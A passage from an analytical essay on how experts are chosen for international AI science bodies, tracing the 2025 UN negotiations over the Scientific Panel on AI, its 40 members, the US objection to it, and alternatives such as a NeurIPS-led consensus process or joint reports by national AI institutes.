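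The guest list is a separate problem, because the British government drew it up for a diplomatic event, not to represent the world's scientists or states. Only three of the 30 countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in sub-Saharan Africa. The project's defenders can answer that a small group was quick to assemble and that the chair can look elsewhere for writers, senior advisers and reviewers. Recruiting more widely can supply missing expertise, but it does much less for legitimacy, because a government outside the group still has no adviser through whom to see drafts and cannot have a dissent recorded. The rules already allow the organisers to reconsider the membership, so they could invite more countries without giving up the chair's independence.

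As host, Britain has influence that no other participant has. It commissioned the chair, holds the copyright and houses the secretariat, which convenes the panel and handles its comments. Britain agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they find a long-term international home for the report (UK government, 2025), and its AI Security Institute still ran it in February 2026. A host that lost interest could leave the project without staff, and a host that cared too much about a finding could try to influence it through the staff who work close to the draft.

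Some signs are reassuring. Bengio has written that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The Labour government kept both the chair and the secretariat after it replaced the Conservative government that began the project. Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, shares the secretariat's work, so not all the staff answer to the British government. But Mila is Bengio's own institute, so its role does not balance the chair's power.

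That power is considerable, and the rules don't set a term for the chair or a procedure for choosing or removing one. In 2025, though, the British government described his appointment as running for that year. He also co-chairs the UN Panel, so if he misjudges a question, both bodies could make the same mistake.

The rules require the chair to include a breadth of views, report disagreements fairly and recommend no policies. Many of the more than 100 experts who contributed to the 2026 edition would notice if he ignored these rules, but he appointed the writers and senior advisers among them. The government nominees don't owe their seats to him, which makes their right to publish a dissent more valuable than its one recorded use suggests. If the secretariat also published the nominees' comments and the writers' replies, outsiders could judge how the chair uses his discretion, without any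 government gaining a veto.

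## The case for an open call and independent experts

The rules for the UN Panel needed the agreement of the General Assembly, where 193 states have one vote each, so no host government could appoint a chair and leave the rest to him. The states disagreed about how much say they should have in choosing the experts, and they negotiated for eight months in 2025. They agreed on an open call, a list of 40 names from the Secretary-General, and an Assembly vote on that list.

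### What the two sides wanted

The Group of 77 (G77) is a bloc of 134 developing countries that often negotiates together with China. In February 2025 the G77 asked for a structure close to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Representatives of all member governments would meet in a standing plenary, and states would elect a bureau with seats shared fairly among regions. Contributors to working groups would be independent, and would be nominated and reviewed much as IPCC authors are. In March the G77 added that balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility required several tiers, with defined roles for states and for scientists.

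Like developing countries, CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, drew on the example of the climate panel. It proposed a plenary at least once a year at which governments and observer organisations could nominate experts.

The fullest account of the bargaining comes from Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role for governments in nominating experts. The wealthier countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for possible government influence. Oweke took part in this dispute, so his description of the other side calls for some caution, but the successive drafts are consistent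 with his account.

Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies and from the UN itself. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for donors' money and lobby governments for wider mandates. Governments therefore meant to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support.

The G77's interest in nomination is understandable, because many of its members had taken part in none of the earlier international AI initiatives and had little reason to trust someone else to find their scientists. Northern countries also had a reason for their position, since a government that can nominate and elect people can use both powers to reward loyalty.

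### The drafts of 2025

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain wrote the drafts. The table shows how the proposed method changed.

| Date in 2025 | Who would choose the experts | What states would do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A selection committee | Not specified |
| 19 March | The Secretary-General | Nominate experts and elect a separate group of advisers |
| 15 May | A committee of 20 | Nominate and elect half of the committee |
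| 4 June | The Secretary-General | Nominate experts and appoint a "closed list" |
| 24 June | The Secretary-General | Nominate experts and appoint those on the list |
| 17 July | The Secretary-General | Appoint those on the list |
| 26 August (final) | The Secretary-General | Nominate experts and appoint those on the list |

The starting point was the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations. It proposed an open nomination process under a selection committee but did not specify who would sit on the committee, which was the point in dispute.

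The March draft, known as the zero draft, divided the panel into two committees. ICC (2025), the response of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reproduces its wording. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 from names put forward by states, other stakeholders and an international network of AI experts. This committee would define the research areas, set up the working groups and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. States would have filled two thirds of the panel's seats, but the Advisory Committee would have worked under the Expert Committee's lead.

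The ICC liked the Expert Committee's small size and asked that it include private-sector scientists. It also wanted to know how the Assembly would elect the advisers. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, written in response to the same draft, would have given states a more direct role by making the 40 advisers member states instead of individuals.

Delegations went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timeline on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The 15 May text merged the two committees into a single panel of 40. CADE, a civil society project that tracked the talks, reports in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) that an Independent Appointment Committee would choose and appoint all the panel's members. States would nominate ten of the committee's members and elect them through a new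 Plenary on AI, and the Secretary-General would name the other ten. The plenary would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input.

This was the closest any of these drafts came to what the G77 had asked for in February, but it was still a compromise. If the appointment committee had decided by majority vote, the ten members elected by states would have needed at least one vote from the Secretary-General's ten to appoint anyone.

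The next draft, which came out less than three weeks later, included neither the committee nor the plenary. In their covering letter, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), described "bridging proposals" meant to resolve disagreements. They planned to move soon to a silence procedure, as in the talks on the Global Digital Compact. The 4 June version of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* introduced the open call. The Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to nominations from states and others, then recommend a "closed list" of 40, which presumably meant that the Assembly could accept or reject the list but not replace individual names.

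This draft drew complaints from opposite directions. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy, praised the May committee and called the June text a "clear regression" towards a more state-centred process. It also reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft, partly because they wanted stronger provisions to help developing countries write their own AI policies. On the choice of experts, each side had a point. Compared with the May text, states had lost their half of the appointment committee but gained a final vote on the members. The power they lost was probably more useful, because the people who draw up a list can choose between individuals, while an assembly can only accept or reject the whole list.

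The next version of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 24 June, dropped the word "closed" but gave the Assembly no express power to amend the list. It allowed no more than two panel members of the same nationality and excluded UN employees. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described these as sharper rules on representation and independence.

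The 17 July version of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* dropped the reference to states' nominations. It also changed the limit of two people of the same nationality to two with the same affiliation. In principle, a dozen Americans could have served together if they came from enough institutions, although the Secretary-General would still have had to consider geographical balance. The draft added a requirement that he consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported the new limit and the language on development but did not mention the removal of the nominations clause, which the G77 had most reason to care about.

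*AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision on 1 August. The resolution the Assembly adopted on 26 August again included states' nominations and the limit on nationality, alongside the one on affiliation. The June drafts had also included a request that the Secretary-General consider "other nominations", but the adopted text does not, so states are the only nominators it mentions.

On the day of adoption, Iraq delivered the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) for the developing countries. The statement thanked Kenya for representing the group throughout the talks and recalled that the group had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes". The group then joined the consensus.

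### The final rule

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) required the Secretary-General to publish his criteria, launch an open call and recommend 40 people, chosen for expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. It left him a good deal of freedom, with no rule for weighing these aims against one another.

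The UN Secretary-General must give states' nominations "due consideration", which means he has to look at a government's nominee but need not prefer her to someone who applied independently. Under the biodiversity panel's rule, governments nominate at least 80 per cent of the authors. The UN rule sets no minimum share, and perhaps for that reason both sides could accept it. Oweke writes that governments settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency, and "due consideration" is a fair example of that vagueness.

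The limits are firmer: at most two members per nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.

The final resolution omits two useful provisions from the zero draft. One would have let members serve a second term. The other would have given the first 20 experts two-year terms instead of three-year terms, so that later appointments would be staggered. All 40 terms now end on 11 February 2029, and unless some members return, the panel will lose all its experience at once. The resolution also has no rule for replacing a member who resigns, or for what happens if the Assembly rejects the list.

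### From the call to the list

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) ran for just over five weeks, from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants for the unpaid post had to submit an online form and a CV of no more than three pages, both in English. Anyone who did not submit both was ineligible, so it seems a letter from a ministry could support an application but not replace it.

The UN defined expertise broadly. It invited people who build AI systems, people who apply them in fields such as medicine, climate science and transport, and people who study their effects through ethics, law or risk assessment. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

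After the appointment, Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies had reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He called this review independent. It may have been independent of governments, but the digital office is part of his own administration, and all three bodies supply staff to the panel's secretariat.

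The governments wanted to keep the panel separate from the UN and barred UN employees from membership. Oddly, they also gave the selection to the Secretary-General, which left UN organisations to screen everyone who joined.

The UN announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, as Lennon reported, about 14 weeks after the call closed. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* quotes Guterres calling the panel the "first global, fully independent scientific body" devoted to closing the gap in knowledge about AI.

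The process took 140 days from the opening of the call to the Assembly's vote. The IPCC filled 664 places in less than four months through nominations by governments and observer organisations, so an open call is not obviously faster. However, the UN was starting from nothing, and it did not have to wait for 193 ministries to draw up lists of experts.

### The odds and the nationality limit

With 40 seats and at least 2,600 applicants, the average chance of selection was about 1.5 per cent. Nominees to the latest round of the climate panel, the IPCC, had a chance of nearly 18 per cent. The figures are not quite comparable, because IPCC nominees had already been put forward by somebody, while anyone could apply to the UN online. The UN's pool probably included many people with no real prospect of a seat. But if only one applicant in ten was well qualified, the selectors still had 260 good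 candidates, or 6.5 per seat, slightly more than the IPCC's total of 5.7 nominees per place.

The nationality limit made the odds much worse for applicants from countries with many AI researchers. Two seats are 5 per cent of the panel, so any country with more than 5 per cent of the 2,600 applicants, or 130 people, had a below-average success rate even if it won both seats. If 400 Americans applied, at most one in 200 could succeed. In a country with ten applicants and one successful candidate, the rate would be one in ten. The applicant numbers in these two examples are hypothetical because the UN has not published figures for each country.

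The limit alone would have required only 20 nationalities among the 40 members. The biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page show 37, so the selectors evidently spread the seats much more widely than they had to. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and every other country represented has one. Even so, more than 100 countries that had applicants have no member.

Nationality is also a loose guide to where members work. Eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, but only two of them are listed as Americans. The others are listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Italy and the Philippines. No member is a Swiss citizen, although two work at ETH Zurich. Princeton also has two members, the most that the limit on affiliations allows, so the limit may have affected the selection.

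The same is true of companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Going by the biographies, they work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and their nationalities are Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, so none of them takes up an American place.

### Who the members are

The membership looks rather different when sorted by UN regional group than when counted by nationality. The last column shows the equal division planned in the zero draft for its 40 elected advisers.

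| UN regional group | Members | Seats under an equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 8 |
| Africa | 8 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8 |

The "others" in the Western group include the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel, and Türkiye also votes with the group. An equal division would have given each regional group eight seats. The Western group has almost twice that number, Latin America and the Caribbean have half, and Africa has eight. The G77 (2026) nevertheless welcomed the list and recognised the Secretary-General's efforts to ensure "broad geographical representation".

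Seven of the UN Panel's eight African members come from sub-Saharan Africa, which has only three government advisers on the International AI Safety Report. Four of the eight work mainly at universities in Europe or North America. For example, Rita Orji, a Nigerian computer scientist, teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre in his home country.

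The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Roughly two thirds are mainly university academics, and about seven work mainly for companies. Most members are computer scientists, but the selectors took the word "interdisciplinary" seriously and included some unusual choices for a scientific panel on AI. Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of technology, and Sonia Livingstone is an expert on children's rights online. Melahat Bilge Demirköz is a physicist who studies space radiation, and Leslie Teo was chief economist of a Singaporean investment fund before leading the development of a language model for Southeast Asia.

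The open call did not exclude people whom governments already trusted, and some members also hold public roles in their own countries. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

### The vote and the co-chairs

The Assembly voted on 12 February 2026, eight days after the announcement. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), records 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The United States, which regarded the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, had requested the vote and, with Paraguay, voted against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not record a position. The 117 in favour were about 60 per cent of the membership.

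Several delegations, including Uruguay's speaking for the G77, regretted that there was a vote at all. Mexico's representative praised the balance of disciplines and regions but regretted that the vote covered "the list as a whole". A government that objected to one person, as Ukraine did to the Russian member, could oppose all 40 or abstain, but could not vote on that person alone.

Some supporters also made requests. China wanted the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. The European Union, in a statement that another 15 countries joined, called on the members to uphold the panel's "scientific excellence and independence".

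On 3 March the members met and elected their co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, as the resolution requires. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed both co-chairs.

### What is not public

The UN published its criteria before the selection, and the members' names and short biographies after it. Its brief accounts of the selection itself do not give the candidates' scores, the weight of each criterion, the shortlist or any disagreements among the reviewers. They also do not break down the applicants by country, sex or profession, so outsiders know that women hold 19 of the 40 seats, but not whether women were a larger or smaller share of the applicants. The IPCC publishes figures of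 this kind for its authors.

The UN's most important omission is not saying how many applicants had a government's nomination or which members did. UNRIC's summary of Ukraine's speech mentions "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation", but it is unclear whether this refers to a formal nomination.

Without these numbers, no one can tell what "due consideration" meant in practice. Suppose governments nominated 300 of the 2,600 applicants. If 30 of the 40 members came from those 300, a nominee had a 10 per cent chance of a seat and everyone else had about 0.4 per cent, so the open call would have been largely a formality. If only five members came from the 300, nominees had a 1.7 per cent chance and the others 1.5 per cent, so a government's support would have made almost no difference. The UN could publish these two totals without naming any unsuccessful applicant, and that would settle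 the question.

### Why this may be the better method

The simplest argument for an open call is that scientists can become candidates without anyone's permission. Her government might not nominate Inés Pereira, the invented statistician from Montevideo, because she has criticised its use of AI in public services or because the official who draws up the nominations does not know her. Under the IPCC's rules she would then need to find an observer organisation willing to nominate her, whereas the UN Panel required only a form and a CV.

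An open call may most help experts who have moved abroad. A ministry looking for experts will probably start with its own country's universities, and could easily overlook a citizen who teaches in Princeton or Zurich. The UN Panel has several members who teach outside their home countries. Their governments may have nominated them, but the selection method did not require it.

Dividing the appointment process among several parties also makes it harder for one government to influence who serves. Anyone can apply, the Secretary-General selects, the Assembly appoints, and the members elect their own chairs. A government that wanted to place a loyal official on the panel would have to get that person past reviewers it does not control. To keep out a critic, it would have to persuade the Secretary-General to drop the name or a majority of states to reject the other 39 candidates as well. These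 barriers matter more for the UN Panel, whose members are responsible for their report, than they would for the International AI Safety Report's government advisers, who only comment on a draft.

The method also lets governments vote on the panel's members without giving them control over what the panel writes. According to the UN, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, so states have to accept them or at least argue against them in public. A government that voted for the list cannot easily disown the panel. Its commitment is weaker than under the IPCC's procedure, because governments did not elect the members one by one or agree an outline of the report. But the commitment is broader than for the Safety Report, because every UN member state could vote.

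The reaction to the list is some evidence that the compromise worked. In June 2025 the G77 could not support the draft, and according to Oweke the northern countries would not accept a channel for government influence. Eight months later both the G77 and the European Union welcomed the 40 members. In a statement to the Global Dialogue (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS), the EU called it critical that the panel work "free of any external pressure or influence". Governments that had disagreed about the method were content with the outcome, though this doesn't prove that the selectors found the best people.

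In a speech to the panel, Guterres reminded members that their assessments should be independent of "any Government, company or institution, including the United Nations", according to a UN press release. This is easier for members who applied on their own and do not owe their seats to a ministry.

The weak point is the Secretary-General's discretion. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* argues that a panel chosen from his shortlist and appointed by states has yet to show that it is independent of them. The Assembly had little formal power over any one member, but a Secretary-General who needs a majority has a reason to leave out candidates a large bloc would dislike. He can do this before anyone sees the list, and nobody outside the process can tell whether it happened.

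The appointment committee in the May draft would have made such quiet accommodation harder, because 20 people would have had to accept or overlook it. It would also have taken longer, and states would first have had to argue over who sat on the committee. The final rule avoided that argument by leaving the choice to one official. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so if states keep the panel after their review in 2027, his successor will choose the next 40 members with the same freedom.

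## The case against a UN panel, and the alternatives

A better way of choosing the 40 experts would probably not satisfy the United States, because its government objects to the UN doing this work at all. Scientists could instead look for consensus through their own conferences, a separate body could take over risk assessment, or national AI institutes could report jointly.

### The American objection

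At the General Assembly's February 2026 meeting, the American delegate expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". According to UNRIC, she called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

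Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission. It reports that she also said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was worried about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

The complaint about transparency has some merit, and the UN could largely answer it by publishing the missing figures on applicants and government nominees.

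Authoritarian influence is harder to judge. China has two members and Russia one, too few to outvote the other 37, but the resolution does not specify how the panel should settle disagreements. The British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

No change to how members are selected would answer the argument about the UN's mandate. The UN General Assembly's decision to limit the panel to non-military AI is in tension with that argument, because it excludes the part of the subject closest to peace and security, which the United States considers a proper task for the UN. American governments have taken part in UN discussions of that part. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI in 2024, as The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems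 grow more powerful* (2026) reports.

Despite the objection, the panel kept its two American members, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, who serve in a personal capacity.

UNRIC's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote against the list.

### From consensus to opposition

Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote. It could have requested one, as it did the same day on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the American objection that this cooperation was duplicative and distracted the UN from its core mission. The summary mentions no American statement on the AI resolution, though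 it names only some of the speakers.

So the delegation already had most of its later argument in August 2025 but chose not to use it against the panel. Its reasons are unclear. It may have thought that opposing a text backed by every other state was not worth the trouble while the panel had no members.

American policy towards the UN was also hardening. In a December 2025 statement reposted as Human Rights Voices' *Long Form Explanation of Position* (2025), the United States said that it had stopped negotiating resolutions that did not fit the UN's original purpose, and that a vote against them was not a judgement on the merits of the cause. The statement concerned other subjects, but it suggests the February vote had more to do with general policy than with dislike of the 40 people on the list.

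The US position has since become firmer. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026). He wanted each country to legislate for its own people. The United States was still willing to talk to other governments about AI, and was discussing a system with China for notifying each other of serious incidents.

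In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on support for the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. The vote was not a sign that other countries had adopted the American view. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

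The United States complained that Russia's draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Paraguay also voted against it. But the European Union, which had welcomed the panel in February, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Countries that voted against the draft therefore did not necessarily oppose the panel.

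The draft gives some support to the American worry about authoritarian influence. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that its sponsors also wanted wider access to technology for developing countries and a warning against monopolies by a few companies and states. Russia was using a text about the panel to advance its own view of the AI industry. But Brazil and India also voted for it, and influencing a committee resolution is very different from influencing what 40 scientists write. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

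### How far the panel's limits answer the objection

The standard reply is that a panel confined to non-prescriptive reports on existing research cannot regulate or stifle anything. Some of the UN's critics agree that it lacks power. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), published by the American think tank AEI, points out that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions, which would have little effect if the United States or China refused to cooperate.

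This is a convincing answer to the charge of regulation but a less convincing one to the broader worry about competition, because a panel can affect rules that it has no power to write. The climate panel's reports fed into the negotiations that produced the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and Oweke hopes that the UN Panel will give governments a similar shared basis for policy. If an American government expects other countries to use the panel's findings to justify restrictions on American companies, it has a reason to care what the findings are.

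The reply is even weaker for the Global Dialogue. The resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. They would not be binding, but they are a step towards the governance Kratsios warned about. Supporters have been open about this. After the vote in February, Spain's delegate told the Assembly that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

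One of the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, has also made the distinction harder to maintain. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of frontier AI when he addressed the Security Council in September 2026. Under licensing, companies would need official permission for their most advanced systems. Bengio broke no rule, because the ban on prescriptions applies to the panel's report and not to its members' speeches. But the press identified him as co-chair, and a government that already suspected the panel of wanting regulation would have taken the speech as confirmation. The co-chairs could reduce this problem by making clear when they speak only for themselves.

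China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered the Americans by telling the Security Council that opposition to global rules would help some major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". That motive may explain why a leading country would resist shared rules, but it isn't evidence that the UN is the right body to write them.

AEI's other criticisms are about whether the panel can do its job. It expected a body built on consensus among states to be too slow for AI. So far the panel has worked faster than AEI expected, probably because states do not have to approve what it writes. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

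AEI's doubts about funding seem better founded. The resolution provides for staff support "within existing resources" and otherwise relies on voluntary contributions. In November Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

AEI also thought the UN was mixing two aims, research on safe AI and a fairer distribution of its benefits. The preliminary report covers seven areas, ranging from the science of AI to economics, human rights and child safety. A panel of 40 can't have more than a few specialists in each, which is one reason to look at narrower alternatives.

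### Consensus through the scientists' own conference

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University argued for leaving governments out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the best-known scientific meeting in AI. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025.

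Bommasani distinguishes between gathering evidence in one report and finding out what scientists agree on. He thinks the International AI Safety Report does the first well and should stick to it. When he wrote, shortly before the UN Panel took shape, no established body was doing the second.

He proposed three inexpensive trials. A standing working group of prominent researchers and specialists in AI policy would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey scientists' views. The third trial would be public debates, with surveys of participants before and after the conference to measure how far they agreed.

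Nobody would nominate participants for the debates and surveys, since researchers would turn up or respond on their own. The working group needs a selection rule, but the paper doesn't give one. Presumably the conference's leaders would choose its members, with much the same discretion as the Secretary-General has but without a vote by states at the end.

The proposal is strongest on narrow technical questions. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which methods qualify. A working group could compare the available tests, judge whether they measure what they are meant to, and estimate their cost. Legislators would still decide how large a burden to impose.

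A conference is also less exposed to changes of government than an international summit is. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI risks. Two years later in Paris, her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Bommasani expected resistance from within the field. Many researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and some doubt that people who disagree so deeply could reach consensus. A few experts expected AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others considered it an important but normal technology. He replied that people with such different expectations can still agree on how to measure progress or which experiments would reduce their uncertainty.

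That is plausible, but it leaves the hardest questions open. As he acknowledges, critics of the climate panel argue that the search for consensus leads authors to play down extreme outcomes. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a conference might produce useful agreement on test methods but very little on catastrophic risks.

Companies would be another difficulty, since they help fund NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend and run it. Bommasani would manage this much as the conference handles conflicts of interest among paper reviewers. Those rules can stop a reviewer from judging a colleague's paper, but they were not designed for questions in which much of the field has a stake.

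Inés Pereira, the invented statistician in Montevideo, could answer a survey without anyone's permission. But her government would have no more reason to accept the survey's results than any other finding by foreign scientists.

In 2025, NeurIPS already had a track for position papers and had surveyed its participants on other subjects, but it had no role in forming consensus on AI policy. Turning the pilots into an established process would take years of work by volunteers who also have their own research to do.

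### A broad UN panel and a separate report on risk

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 proposal, by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and their colleagues, is less radical. It would keep a broad UN process but have academic experts write fast reports on the most serious risks.

Much of this now exists in the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report, but the two came from separate negotiations and each kept its own way of choosing experts.

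The split means one body can keep working if the other runs into trouble. If states refused to renew the UN Panel in 2027, the Safety Report could continue, and if Britain stopped paying for the Safety Report's secretariat, the UN Panel would still have its members. Having both also combines the Safety Report's speed with the UN Panel's wider reach.

Moving the work on risk outside the UN has not won US support. The United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report in the same month that it voted against the UN Panel's members. The argument about the UN's mandate can't explain its refusal to back the report, so at least part of the American resistance probably has other causes.

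This division gives Uruguay a vote on the broader panel but no adviser on the faster report. That is a disadvantage if its officials most need early warning of a dangerous capability, because the report is more likely to provide it.

Two reports may also disagree. Suppose the Safety Report found growing evidence that AI systems could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and the UN Panel called the same evidence weak. A government that preferred to do nothing could cite the panel to justify this. Such a disagreement is less likely while Bengio helps to lead both bodies, but the case for having two separate bodies would be stronger if different people led them.

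### Joint reports by national institutes

National AI safety and security institutes can test AI systems themselves, which neither body can do. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU had set up such institutes or similar bodies, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

Each government hires its own institute's staff, so there is no international nomination or selection. The staff are public employees and do not serve in a personal capacity. Pereira could contribute only if one of the institutes employed her or asked for her help.

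This arrangement comes closest to what the US government says it wants. Lovelace spoke of cooperation among "like-minded nations", and Kratsios told the Security Council that his government had worked with leading companies on testing new models, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. The British and American institutes tried the arrangement on a small scale in late 2024, when they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

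Those reports described new tests on single models, which is a different task from weighing a whole literature. The results also need careful interpretation. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and that Britain's institute does not think evaluations can yet certify a system as safe. A model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help an untrained person make a weapon. Someone has to compare the results with other evidence before a minister can use them.

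Joint reports by the institutes would probably have less legitimacy outside the countries that wrote them. Most governments have no institute and would be reading a few wealthy states' conclusions about companies based mainly in one of those states. The institutes are also closer to their governments than any panel is, so a minister who disliked a finding might be able to delay it, and a new government could change an institute's priorities.

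Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give the institutes far more power. A network of institutes would oversee audits of the most advanced models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The United States would presumably reject this even more firmly than it rejected the UN Panel, which can only publish a report.

A more modest combination would need no treaty. The institutes could publish the results of joint tests, and the UN Panel could weigh them against the rest of the evidence, since it is allowed to use any existing research and consult outside experts informally.

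## Whether balanced representation costs expertise

A joint report by national institutes would come from the few countries that can already test advanced AI. The UN Panel, by contrast, has 40 members of 37 nationalities. Some critics argue that if a handful of countries build the technology, choosing members partly by region, gender and level of development will leave out people who understand it best. Rahimi-Midani (2025) warned in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* that the limit of two members per nationality might exclude "world-class talent".

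Supporters of balance reply that a panel drawn from the leading countries would miss harms in other countries, and that those countries' governments would ignore it. The Tribune reported that Guterres said the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

The UN rules treat regional balance, gender balance and level of development as aims, without quotas.

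### Who sits on the UN Panel

The UN has published a brief biography of each member, often a single sentence, so some relevant experience must be missing. The counts below include each member once, under the nationality the UN lists and what seems to be their main field.

By UN regional group, 22 members come from Africa, Asia-Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean, and 18 from the two groups that cover Europe and its Western partners. The split by income is less even, with about 23 members who are citizens of countries the World Bank classes as high-income, 14 of middle-income countries and three of low-income ones (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda). The income figures are approximate because countries move between income groups.

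Thirty-two members work in computing or AI. The other eight are two physicists, a physician, an economist, a philosopher, a journalist, an expert on children's rights and a specialist in AI governance.

Experience with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is much rarer. Only two members, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind and Maximilian Nickel at Meta, clearly do research at companies that train such models. Barral works on healthcare, and Nickel's is the only biography on the panel that describes research on frontier AI. A looser count would add five people: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft; Silvio Savarese of Salesforce; Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank; Leslie Teo, whose team builds a language model for Southeast Asia; and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

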